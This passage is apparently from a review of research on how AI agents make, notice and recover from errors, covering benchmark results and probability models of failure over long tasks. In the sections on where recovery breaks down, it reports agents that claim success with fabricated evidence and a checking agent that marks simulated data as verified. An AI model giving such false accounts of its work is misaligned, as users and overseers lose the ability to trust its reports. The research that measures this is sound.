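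### Newer models and other tasks

For the models of late 2026, most published results cover either how often agents err or how well they recover. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), which tests agents on simulated physical tasks, comes closest to comparing both. Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 16 of the 28 planning episodes in which it made an execution error (57%), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48 of 105 (46%). If both attempted the same number of episodes, Opus made errors in almost four times as many, and the difference in how often they erred would account for about 85% of the gap in episodes lost after an error. The difference in recovery rates is small enough to be due to chance. These errors were mostly technical, such as malformed code, and often easy to fix. In one episode, Opus's first two rounds of code failed before anything in the simulation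 had moved, but it reached full marks by round seven.

Other tests show that new models differ in recovery. In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) had six models each attempt 150 tasks modelled on missions from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They marked the first error by hand in the 565 of 900 runs that had one, then checked whether the agent was making progress again within ten decisions. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra recovered in 65.7% of those runs and its GPT-6.1-Sol in 49.3%, while the other four models recovered in 21.6% to 25.6%. The other four almost certainly made errors in more runs too, since they failed 61% to 76% of the tasks, while the two OpenAI models failed about 34%.

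Astra and Sol succeeded at nearly the same rate (66.4% and 66.0%), despite the 16-point difference in recovery. Chen and colleagues measured only whether the agent resumed progress after its first error, so Sol may have made fewer errors, or Astra may have recovered but failed later.

In *SecondChance*, every model starts from the same recorded errors, so how often each model errs doesn't affect the comparison. Recovery was rare and varied between models. In one of the three environments, GPT-6.1-Sol made all eight of the complete recoveries achieved without help. Across all the environments, though, Sol completed only 16% of its recoveries unaided.

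Agents' error rates vary at least as widely as their recovery. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) gave nine models 224 tasks on copies of office services such as Slack and Google Calendar, and used one of the nine, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to label the errors. Gemini found reasoning failures in 32.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's runs and 86.5% of Llama 4 Scout's. Without Llama, an outlier, the highest rate is still 63.0%, about twice DeepSeek's. The labels may exaggerate the spread, since Gemini may have looked harder for faults in runs that failed. Pysklo and colleagues report recovery by type of error, not by model, but they do show that models respond differently when an action fails. Among runs with some recovery attempt, Llama repeated a failed action unchanged in 40.8% and DeepSeek in 2.8%.

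An agent can also make more errors because it attempts more. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a set of runs on scientific tasks, a Claude model made 2.5 errors per run. The average for the three leading models, including Claude, was 1.0, so the other two must have averaged only about 0.25. Most of Claude's errors were misuse of tools, and it attempted more complex tool use than the others. Errors per run is therefore an imperfect measure of how careful an agent is.

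### Does recovery depend on the agent or the task?

In the 1992 surgical study, complications depended mainly on the patient, while death after a complication depended more on the hospital. The largest relevant study suggests that agents don't follow this pattern. If they did, recovery would depend mainly on the agent.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and science. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs overall, but the rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in command-line work. Differences between scaffolds followed the tasks each scaffold had run on. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between fields to feedback, because tests in software engineering expose mistakes and confirm repairs. They describe these contrasts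 as directional, since the samples behind them are smaller, and the mix of models also varied between fields.

The same researchers argue that error frequency is not the main reason agents fail on long tasks, because agents so rarely catch and reverse their first mistake. This is good evidence that agents recover poorly, but if they all do, the differences between them may still come from how often they err. The researchers also define errors strictly, counting only steps that lead away from every path to a solution, which leaves out many of the slips that agents repair easily.

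Better information can reduce errors and improve recovery at the same time. When Pysklo and colleagues gave agents the documentation for the service they were using, the rate of reasoning failures fell by 25.9 percentage points, and the rate of recovery from them rose by 20.8 points. An agent may therefore look better at recovery simply because it knows the software.

Training, however, can change how often an agent errs without much changing how well it recovers. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured both in Qwen3-8B, a small model that made errors in 83.7% of its runs and repaired 18.7% of the faulty steps. A standard form of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, reduced its errors but left its recovery rate largely unchanged. If larger models respond the same way, developers who train mainly for task success will produce agents that differ more in how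 often they err than in how well they recover. The two Claude models in ReInBench don't fit that prediction neatly, since the newer one made about half as many errors per run and also repaired a much larger share of them.

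## How much does recovery matter over a long task?

Recovery matters more in longer tasks. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making an error at each step, and any error it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it repairs none of its errors, it will finish 82% of 10-step tasks but only 13% of 100-step tasks. If it repairs four fifths of them, it will finish 96% of the 10-step tasks and 67% of the 100-step tasks.

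### Independent steps without repair

The simplest model assumes that every step has the same chance q of an error, that errors are independent, and that the agent never repairs one. The agent then succeeds only if it gets all N steps right:

chance of success = (1 − q)^N

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task the agent can finish with a given chance of success:

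N = ln(chance of success) ÷ ln(1 − q)

An agent with an error rate of 2% per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 1%, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can handle.

Real agents often repair an error and finish the task, so the assumption that every error is fatal is too strict.

### Adding repair

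In an appendix, Wang and colleagues give a model with three states:

- In the *clean* state, the agent makes an error with probability q at each step and becomes contaminated.
- In the *contaminated* state, it repairs the error with probability r at each step and returns to the clean state. With probability b, the error ruins the task. Otherwise the agent stays contaminated.
- The *failed* state is permanent.

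Here r is the chance of repair at each step, not the share of errors that the agent eventually repairs. To get that share, call it s, add up the chances of repair at the first step after the error, the second, and so on:

s = r + (1 − r − b)r + (1 − r − b)²r + … = r ÷ (r + b)

The remaining errors, a share b ÷ (r + b), ruin the task. Since new errors arrive at a rate of q per step:

failure rate per step ≈ q × b ÷ (r + b) = q(1 − s)

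chance of success ≈ (1 − q(1 − s))^N

This is the earlier identity for unrepaired errors, written per step. It is approximate because it ignores the time the agent spends contaminated, but it works well when q is small compared with r + b. The table uses q = 0.02.

| Steps in the task | No repair | Errors halved, or half of them repaired | Four fifths of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 96% |
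| 100 | 13% | 37% | 67% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 13% |

The middle column applies to halving either q or 1 − s, because the failure rate depends only on their product.

Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on r, but they reach this conclusion because they vary only r. With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the share of runs that have not failed after 100 steps from 11% to 64%. At r = 0.25, the agent repairs five sixths of its errors. Cutting the error rate to a sixth of its value, with no repair, would increase the share to 67%.

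Improving recovery by one percentage point helps more when an agent already recovers well. The length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of finishing is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − s), where s is the share of errors it repairs. Raising s from 0 to 10% increases that length by about a ninth, while raising s from 80% to 90% doubles it, from 173 steps to 346 in the example.

The approximation is least accurate for agents that leave errors uncorrected. In the Wang example without repair, it predicts that 5% of runs succeed, but 11% have not yet failed. More than half of those surviving runs contain an error that has not yet caused a failure, so whether they count as successes depends on what the test checks.

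### When repair and avoidance are not interchangeable

An error can do damage before the agent repairs it, and avoiding the error would prevent that damage. Errors last 1 ÷ (r + b) steps on average. An agent with r = 0.4 and b = 0.1 and one with r = 0.04 and b = 0.01 both repair 80% of their errors, but the first agent's errors last two steps on average and the second's last twenty. If the error is a wrong price in an online shop, customers see it for ten times as long with the second agent.

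Repair also takes steps. If an agent makes one error in every five steps of useful work, and each repair takes five steps, it spends half its run on repairs.

Some errors are irreversible. If they make up a share i of all errors, the failure rate becomes q × (i + (1 − i)(1 − s)), and even perfect repair of the others only lowers it to q × i. With q = 0.02 and one error in ten irreversible, an agent that repairs everything it can will finish 82% of 100-step tasks, and it can only improve on that by making fewer errors.

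Errors also differ in how likely they are to ruin the task, so b is an average. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* reports that gaps in evidence were the most common error, but that runs containing them failed less often than runs containing several rarer kinds of error, including missed checks and misread constraints. An agent could repair most of its errors and still fail often if it did not repair these rarer ones.

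### Do errors lead to more errors?

The model also assumes that an error does not make the next one more likely. *SWE-agent* (2024), which describes a coding agent running on GPT-4 Turbo, gave an early sign that this might be wrong. The agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once an attempt had failed, which implies that about 78% worked on the first attempt. So after one failure, the agent was less likely to succeed with all its remaining attempts than with a single attempt at a fresh edit.

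That result is now old. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, compares failed runs by older and newer models and finds the newer ones markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. The SWE-agent figures also have a simpler explanation, since edits that fail once tend to be the difficult ones.

The same problem affects any measure based on how errors cluster. *ReCAPA* (2026) defines an error propagation rate as the chance of an error k steps after an earlier error, minus the chance k steps after a correct step. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of error at each step, and half are hard, with a 19% chance. The chance of an error is then about 18% after an earlier error and 9% after a correct step, because most errors occur on hard tasks. The propagation rate is 9 points, even though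 no error has caused another.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reduces this problem by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. The data cover 22 models, each attempting 108 office and technical tasks three times. Lee calls a tool off-path for a task if at most half of the successful runs on that task used it. One off-path call raised the chance that the next call was also off-path by 22.7 percentage points, more than doubling it. But an off-path call is not necessarily an error, and some of this increase may come from agents that used several off-path tools in a row while following an unusual but valid route.

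Sinha and colleagues have the best causal evidence, because they controlled the errors themselves. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. They then rewrote each model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

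The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were. This held even for very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Most leading agents now reason this way, so this effect may be small in current systems. The experiment tested only one family of reasoning models, though, and adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work.

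Removing old turns from the history also helped, and is practical here because the model needs only the latest total. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers helped one model family at first but filled up its context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

When errors cause more errors, repair can help more than the simple formula predicts. Suppose that at each step, an unrepaired error has a 10% chance of ruining the task and a 5% chance of causing another error. Raising the chance of repair from 10% to 40% per step increases the share of errors repaired from 50% to 80%, which alone would cut fatal errors by a factor of 2.5. It also shortens the average life of an error from five steps to two, so each error causes fewer new ones, and fatal errors fall by a factor of three in total. This extra benefit disappears if the old mistake stays in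 the agent's history and keeps causing errors after the repair.

For a given average error rate, positive correlation concentrates errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs with none. In the example of easy and hard tasks, 51% of 10-step runs would be free of errors, compared with 35% if every task had the same 10% error rate. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that errors must be positively correlated, because agents' reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict. The observation may be right, but correlation does not explain it. A faster fall in reliability requires an error rate that is higher on longer tasks or rises during them.

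### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of the independent-steps formula in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measures a task's length by how long a person would need to complete it, and assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. Doubling the task's length then squares the chance of success.

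If Ord's model were exactly right, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would be about 3.1 times shorter than the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR found that it was four to six times shorter, so success falls off more gradually with length than the model predicts. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis and concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task proceeds.

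That conclusion does not follow from the success curve either. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the same curve could occur if each task had a constant risk of failure but the risk differed between tasks. When tasks are very long, the agent fails nearly all the hard ones but still completes many of the easy ones, so the average curve flattens.

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the risk per minute is constant within each task, two successes in a row on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task of similar difficulty. If the risk rises during a task, two successes on the shorter task should be more likely.

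Ruiqi Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of declining risk for any model. In the older of two data releases, pairs of runs that started at different times pointed to a rising risk for all five leading models. In the newer release, three of the five leading models that allowed the same comparison showed a rising risk, but none of ten did when the analysis used only tasks that people had actually timed.

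A rising risk would not prove that errors cause more errors, because longer tasks may be harder per minute. The three-state model also produces a rising risk at the start of a run without that effect, because an agent has to make an error before that error can ruin the task.

It is still uncertain whether such a simple model fits real agents. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits similar models, with more states, to records of runs and checks whether the current state is enough to predict the next one. On seven controlled sets of runs, the predicted reliability was within about five percentage points of the result on held-out data. The method has not yet been tested on raw runs from the standard agent benchmarks.

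### Is there a law of recoverability?

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, claim to have found a general relationship between how efficiently an agent recovers and how much it loses through imperfect recovery. They define two quantities:

- The *efficiency score* is the share of runs that succeed, reduced according to how many tokens they use: ES = success rate ÷ (1 + λC), where C is the relative cost and λ is set to 0.5.
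- The *expected recovery regret* is the agent's total loss minus the loss of the best possible recovery method. Each step adds to the loss if it ends in an unresolved tool failure, and also adds a charge for tokens. Later steps count for less, by a factor γ of 0.9 per step.

The proposed law is:

regret ≈ (1 − ES) ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, regret is ten times the shortfall in efficiency. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu tested this on four sets of tool-use tasks, using open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and several recovery methods. Predicted regret was very close to measured regret, at 1.86 against 1.87 for the best method and 6.88 against 7.17 for an agent with no recovery method. They chose λ and γ in advance and fitted nothing to the results.

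This agreement is doubtful because the published regret values do not match the published definition of regret. Nobody knows the best possible method, so the researchers measured regret against the best method they had tested. That method should therefore have a regret of zero, but the lowest value they report is 1.87.

The derivation is also weaker than the result. It gives an upper limit on regret that includes an unknown constant, which Vuddanti and Chittiprolu absorb into the scale of the efficiency score. At most, this supports a claim that regret rises in proportion to inefficiency, not that the factor is exactly ten. Some relationship is almost guaranteed, because success and low cost both raise the efficiency score and reduce regret. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that the shared reference method may explain part of the close fit, and they have not tried a different method.

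Even if the numbers hold up, the law covers only a small part of recovery. The tests used faults in tools, not agents' own bad decisions. The law assumes that faults keep the same pattern over time, that retries are limited, and that recovery leaves no lasting changes, a condition the researchers say autonomous agents will inevitably break. It also has no separate terms for how often an agent makes errors and how often it fixes them, so two agents with the same success rate and cost get the same predicted regret, even if one rarely makes errors and the other constantly makes and fixes them.

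In the same experiments, a recovery score that deducts points for extra tool calls fell from 86 at the second step to 59.5 at the sixth for the best method, and from 34.8 at the first step to zero at the sixth for the agent without any such method. If the chance of repair falls like this during a run, a recovery rate measured on short tasks will overstate how well the agent recovers on long ones.

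## Where does recovery break down?

Recovery usually breaks down at the first step, because the agent does not notice that anything is wrong. Agents that do notice a problem still fail to recover most of the time, often because they repair the wrong thing or only part of the damage.

### One error from start to finish

Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which an agent built on GPT-5 had to create a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. At step 6 it tried to set up a branch for its work, again saw no output, and carried on. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. It first got an error message, "not a git repository", at step 23, when it tried to save the finished site to the repository. Printing the current folder at any point between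 steps 2 and 23 would have exposed the mistake, but nothing on the screen prompted the agent to do so.

For each of the 1,184 failed runs in their study, the annotators marked the steps at which the decisive error (the one that led to the failure), lock-in and the first visible sign of trouble occurred. These were steps 2, 6 and 23 in the website run. Across all the failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first visible sign, where there was one, at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the agent typically made the decisive error about a quarter of the way through and saw no sign of it until past the middle.

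The median window for repair, from the decisive error to lock-in, was one step. This is shorter than the gap between steps 7 and 12 because the windows varied so much. About 39% of decisive errors left no step for repair, while 44% left three or more, and 239 runs stayed recoverable for over ten steps.

Repair may still be possible after lock-in, even though the annotators never saw it succeed. At step 23, for example, the agent could presumably still have found the repository and moved its pages there. The one-step window is therefore better evidence of how soon agents stop making useful attempts than of how soon the damage becomes permanent.

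### What causes the decisive error?

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to misuse of information the agent already had, 32.8% to missing knowledge or skill, and 9.4% mostly to obstacles in the environment. Misuse of information was the largest category in all 21 systems, ranging from 44% to 80%. The most common single cause was acting on an unchecked assumption, at 30.7%. Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement accounted for another 14.9%.

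In one example, an agent built on Google's Gemini had to create a shared folder in a system directory. It began its command with `sudo`, which runs other commands with administrator rights, and got an error that `sudo` could not be found. The program was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually created the folder in its own home directory. Its final check showed that this was `/root`, the administrator's home directory, which suggests that it had administrator rights from the start.

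One quick check would expose many errors of this kind. But an agent has no obvious reason to check something it already treats as true, and its later steps all make sense if that assumption is correct.

### Do agents notice their errors?

Hu and colleagues used CUA-Recovery to test whether agents recover from their own errors. They built long office tasks on a simulated desktop with up to 17 applications and collected failed runs by six agents on 100 of these tasks. For each failure, they located the root cause and repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes. They then replayed the run and stopped it 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause, which produced 2,250 faulty states. Each agent resumed its own failed runs from these states, with up to 100 more steps and no warning that anything was wrong.

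A judge model read the agent's first three passages of reasoning after the agent took over, and counted the error as noticed if the agent recognised a problem in the earlier work. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors, and none completed more than 25.5% of its cases, even though one success in three tries was enough. The table gives the percentage of errors noticed, then the percentage of cases completed, for the three strongest agents.

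| Steps after the root cause | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 18.9 / 0.0 | 13.9 / 11.6 |
| 5 | 26.7 / 24.3 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 7.8 / 8.6 |
| 10 | 32.3 / 20.9 | 39.1 / 4.5 | 10.0 / 7.4 |
| 15 | 28.6 / 20.1 | 22.7 / 5.3 | 11.1 / 11.8 |
| 20 | 16.2 / 25.5 | 18.8 / 7.7 | 18.5 / 23.1 |
| 25 | 21.0 / 18.9 | 27.3 / 0.0 | 15.0 / 9.1 |

Noticing errors and completing tasks do not rise and fall together. Claude noticed the most errors at five steps and completed nothing there, while GPT-5.5 noticed the fewest at 20 steps and completed the most. Hu and colleagues also divided individual runs by whether the agent had noticed the error. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of the runs that noticed it passed, against 12.2% of those that did not. (An automatic check of the final state scored these runs, whereas a judge model scored the completions in the table, so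 the two sets of pass rates are not comparable.)

The gap of 3.4 points is only a rough measure of how much noticing an error helps. An agent that recognised the error in its fourth passage of reasoning counts as unaware, which would narrow the gap. Agents may also be more likely to notice obvious errors, which are perhaps easier to fix, and that would widen it. Agents still failed in about 84% of the runs in which they noticed the error. Hu and colleagues report that agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged, or repaired only some of the consequences.

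An agent's skill at a task is a poor predictor of how often it notices its own errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the shorter source tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of its errors. OpenCUA-72B, a much weaker agent, solved 5.1% and noticed up to 26.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a strong agent avoids or repairs obvious errors, so the errors in its failures may be subtler. But Kimi-K3 still missed some noticeable errors. Immediately after the root cause, a model trained on examples of recovery noticed 25.0% of Kimi-K3's errors, while Kimi-K3 noticed 13.9%.

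These rates cover only errors that had already ruined a run, not those the agent repaired the first time. That helps explain why they are so much worse than the repair rates in ReInBench. The table also rests on few cases from the strongest agents. The top three supplied only 383 of the 2,250 states, and GPT-5.5 only 69.

### Evidence that agents did not use

Many errors are hard to see at first. In CUA-Recovery, the median error took 17 steps to become explicit, and 60% of those that surfaced did so only at the last step of the run. Less direct evidence often appears earlier, but agents tend not to use it.

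Wang and colleagues, at Villanova University, looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide the work. Two systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, produced 88 of these runs while trying to answer research questions. A separate instance of the AI model Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form, including where the error entered, whether anything in the record contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

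In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on as before. These two groups make up 88% of the runs with evidence. In one of these runs, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

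In a similar case from CUA-Recovery, an agent called EvoCUA-32B tried to type a command, but the text never reached the terminal. The empty prompt meant that nothing was running, but the agent described the command as still in progress and waited 96 times in a row, until it ran out of steps.

The Villanova percentages are less certain than they look. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much human annotators would agree with Claude about the evidence. The corpus did include human labels for the decisive mistake in the 88 question-answering runs, and Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that label in 59% of them. Knowing that a run failed also makes it easier to see that a line contradicts a belief. In 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter caused a crash that ended the agents' work, so some agents may have lost the chance to use the evidence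 later.

Wang and colleagues also report that no response in any of the 95 runs removed the error, but this is almost entirely a result of studying only failed runs. If a response had removed the error, the run would probably have succeeded, or the annotator would have traced the failure to a different error. The 88% figure is also affected, though less so, because there were no successful runs for comparison.

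Agents responded in some way in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind the old plan, so the agents fell back into the same loop in a different form.

### Repairing the wrong problem

Coding agents show the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues grouped the failed runs by the agent's main behaviour after lock-in and counted how many of the later steps each behaviour took up.

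| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |

The failures in the first row were the most expensive. The agents detected that something was wrong, but they often made plausible repairs for the wrong fault and rarely rechecked their diagnosis.

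Successful repairs took a median of five steps and failed ones twelve. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that developers cap the effort an agent spends on a repair. The figures don't quite support this, because harder errors take longer to fix and a cap would cut off slow repairs that would have worked. They also recommend having the agent re-examine its diagnosis once a repair runs past the usual length, which would be safer.

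An agent can sometimes recover without a full diagnosis by returning to a point before the error, but agents rarely try this on their own. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) took desktop runs that agents had completed successfully, replayed them to an intermediate point, and then pushed them off course for one or five steps. It tested whether an agent had returned to the earlier state by comparing the screens and replaying the rest of the original actions to see if the task still succeeded. EvoCUA-32B restored the state less than 1% of the time when it simply carried on with the task. In the one-step version, telling agents to go back and showing them the target screen raised success by an average of 17.86 percentage points.

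The instruction also told the agents that something was wrong, so the gain reflects help with both noticing the error and repairing it. The test is also strict, because an agent can correct a mistake without returning to exactly where it was before. Still, the test shows that agents can sometimes undo their steps but seldom do so unprompted.

Trying to go back can also do harm. When Bang and colleagues added this kind of recovery to full tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. With only two runs per setting, these changes could be noise, but a failed repair can lead to further mistakes. In one recorded case, the agent failed to restore the font menu it needed, assumed the menu was open anyway, and tried to scroll through it.

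### Lost context, misplaced trust or wrong diagnosis?

The best-supported explanation for why agents fail after noticing an error is that they misdiagnose it. When they don't notice an error, it is probably sometimes because they trust their own history too much. The evidence that lost context causes failures is weaker.

The agents in CUA-Recovery could see only the 20 most recent steps, so 25 steps after the root cause, they could no longer see the screenshot that showed it. All four agents that completed any cases at 20 steps completed fewer at 25, even though GPT-5.5 and Claude noticed more errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that by then an agent can see the symptoms but not the cause. That is plausible, but the fall in Claude's completion rate from 7.7% to zero could reflect a single case, and the failures tested at 20 steps were not the same set as those tested at 25. Lost context also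 can't explain why agents noticed only 14% to 26% of errors immediately after making them, although there may have been little to see at that point.

Removing old mistakes from an agent's history, so that they can't mislead it, helped in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, where the mistakes existed only in the history. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this on mistakes that had lasting effects. In their task, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right meal or venue for each square. They froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, edited the history, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The score was the share of the next two or three squares needing work that ended up right. These squares usually included the wrong one.

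The models scored 50% with the original history. Adding a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, while a neutral note of the same length made no clear difference. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong value in the grid, the score fell from 50% to 44%. The models may have treated that square as finished, but this doesn't explain most of the loss, which came from other squares.

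A second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues shows more directly how far agents trust the record. They froze runs just after an agent had changed a database, then varied both the confirmation message and whether the change had taken effect. When the change was missing, the models completed 45% of tasks if the message correctly reported failure and 28% if it falsely reported success. Even after a false report of success, the models sent the request again in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the change was present, so they must often have discovered that it was missing.

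Agents may be especially slow to question their own reasoning. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim into a model's reasoning on maths and logic problems and asked it to check its work. They repeated the test with an identical copy of the claim in a user's message, a tool's output or a memory file. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of these changes made the model significantly more likely to say the claim was wrong, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of 30 wrong maths claims in its own reasoning, but 26 of the same 30 in the memory file. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, at least in the one model they tested this way, so the effect didn't come only from drawing attention to the claim.

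This result may not apply well to current agents. Each combination used only 30 short problems, which the researchers had chosen because the model had not pointed out the error in them. Some reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, already rejected nearly all the wrong claims and had little room to improve. Final answers also changed little, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether models point out an error than of whether they repair it.

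Outside readers also miss these errors, so trust in one's own work can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 coding runs and asked whether each run had already passed lock-in. Given only the task's name, Claude caught 18.2% of the runs that had. Given the task's main requirements, it caught 28.8%, and for errors that came from ignoring a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. Claude had no stake in these runs, so it probably missed the errors because the record gave little sign of them. Unlike the agents, though, it could not run a command to check.

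Correctly diagnosing an error may not be enough to recover from it. In a follow-up to the grid experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues gave the models a note that identified the wrong action and the wrong value but not the correct value. This produced no clear improvement, while a note with only the correct value raised the score by 11.7 points. The models seem to have had more trouble finding the correct value than locating the error, perhaps because they had only 24 steps and usually used them all in the main experiment.

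## How can recovery be tested separately from ordinary competence?

An agent that fails after making an error may have been unable to do the task anyway. To measure recovery separately, researchers need either to know how the agent would have done without the error or to give several agents the same error and compare what they do next. Some researchers insert a fault into a task that the agent can already complete. Others save the state of a run just after a real error and let different agents continue from there.

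Inserted faults make it easier to rule out ordinary incompetence, while restored errors are more like the ones agents make in real work. Agents recover poorly in both kinds of test, but much of the evidence comes from small models, and none of it covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Running each task with and without a fault

Sah and colleagues built UndoBench from 36 business workflows, such as renewing a subscription, sending a wire transfer or changing the structure of a database, and kept 12 of them for the final test. An agent attempts each workflow twice with the same random seed, once with everything working and once with a fault. The shared seed is meant to keep the two attempts identical up to the fault. The score uses only the pairs in which the clean attempt succeeded:

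conditional recovery rate = pairs in which both attempts succeeded ÷ pairs in which the clean attempt succeeded

Let Cᵢ be 1 if the clean attempt in pair i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and define Fᵢ the same way for the attempt with the fault. The rate is Σ CᵢFᵢ ÷ Σ Cᵢ.

A plain success rate under faults would mix up ordinary competence and the ability to recover. Suppose one agent completes half of all tasks when nothing goes wrong, and still completes 80% of those when a fault is added. Another agent completes every task when nothing goes wrong, but only 40% of them when a fault is added. If neither agent can complete a faulty task that it fails without the fault, both will finish 40% of the faulty tasks. Their recovery rates are 80% and 40% when measured only on the tasks each agent completes without faults.

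The main experiment tested lost confirmations, in which the service carries out the request but the agent receives only an error. Two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, made 2,880 pairs of attempts. They succeeded in 83.54% of the clean attempts and 39.03% of the faulty ones, and their conditional recovery rate was 46.72%. In about three quarters of the pairs where the faulty attempt failed, the agent completed the same task in the clean attempt.

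Sah and colleagues then ran two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on the same 12 workflows. The two models succeeded in 80.69% and 77.71% of the clean attempts, respectively. Under the simplest recovery method, which repeats a failed call up to three times, their conditional recovery rates were 21.08% and 21.89%, compared with 42.77% for the Llama models.

The retry rule probably left the models few decisions to make, which is a more likely explanation for the gap than the much stronger models being half as good at recovering. After a lost confirmation, repeating the call is the wrong response unless the service can recognise the repeat, so the result depended heavily on the workflow. When Sah and colleagues made every service ignore repeated requests, Gemini and GLM recovered in 97.24% of pairs. There were also only 12 workflows, and rerunning them with new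 seeds does not add new ones. The 95% confidence interval for GLM's 21.89% runs from 0% to 50%. UndoBench's headline gap therefore describes whole systems, each made up of a model, a retry rule and a set of services, and is weak evidence about the models themselves.

Recovery also depends heavily on when the fault occurs. With the same retry rule, Gemini and GLM recovered in 78.44% of pairs when the request failed before taking effect, and in 21.48% when only the confirmation was lost. On four workflows with several linked changes, a fault partway through reduced recovery to zero. A tester could therefore get almost any score between 0% and 78% by choosing the mix of faults.

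Repeating the request was harmless in the cases behind the 78.44% figure, yet more than a fifth of those attempts still failed. Some may have failed for reasons unrelated to the fault, because the agent still had to finish the rest of the workflow. UndoBench can't separate these failures from failed recoveries, because it compares each faulty attempt with a single clean one. A second clean attempt would show how often an agent that succeeded once fails the next time by chance. This check matters most for hosted models, whose output can change between runs even with the same seed.

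The conditional rate can also be unfair to the better agent. Suppose there are 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Agent A can complete only the easy tasks and recovers in 60% of them, so it scores 60%. Agent B can complete all 100 and recovers in 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, so it scores 40%. B matches A on the easy tasks and also recovers on some that A can't do at all, but it scores 20 points lower. Comparing agents only on tasks that both can complete solves this problem. Sah and colleagues did this for the two Llama models, which left ten workflows. The smaller model recovered in 54.17% of pairs and the larger one in 44.50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

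### The same error in a different message

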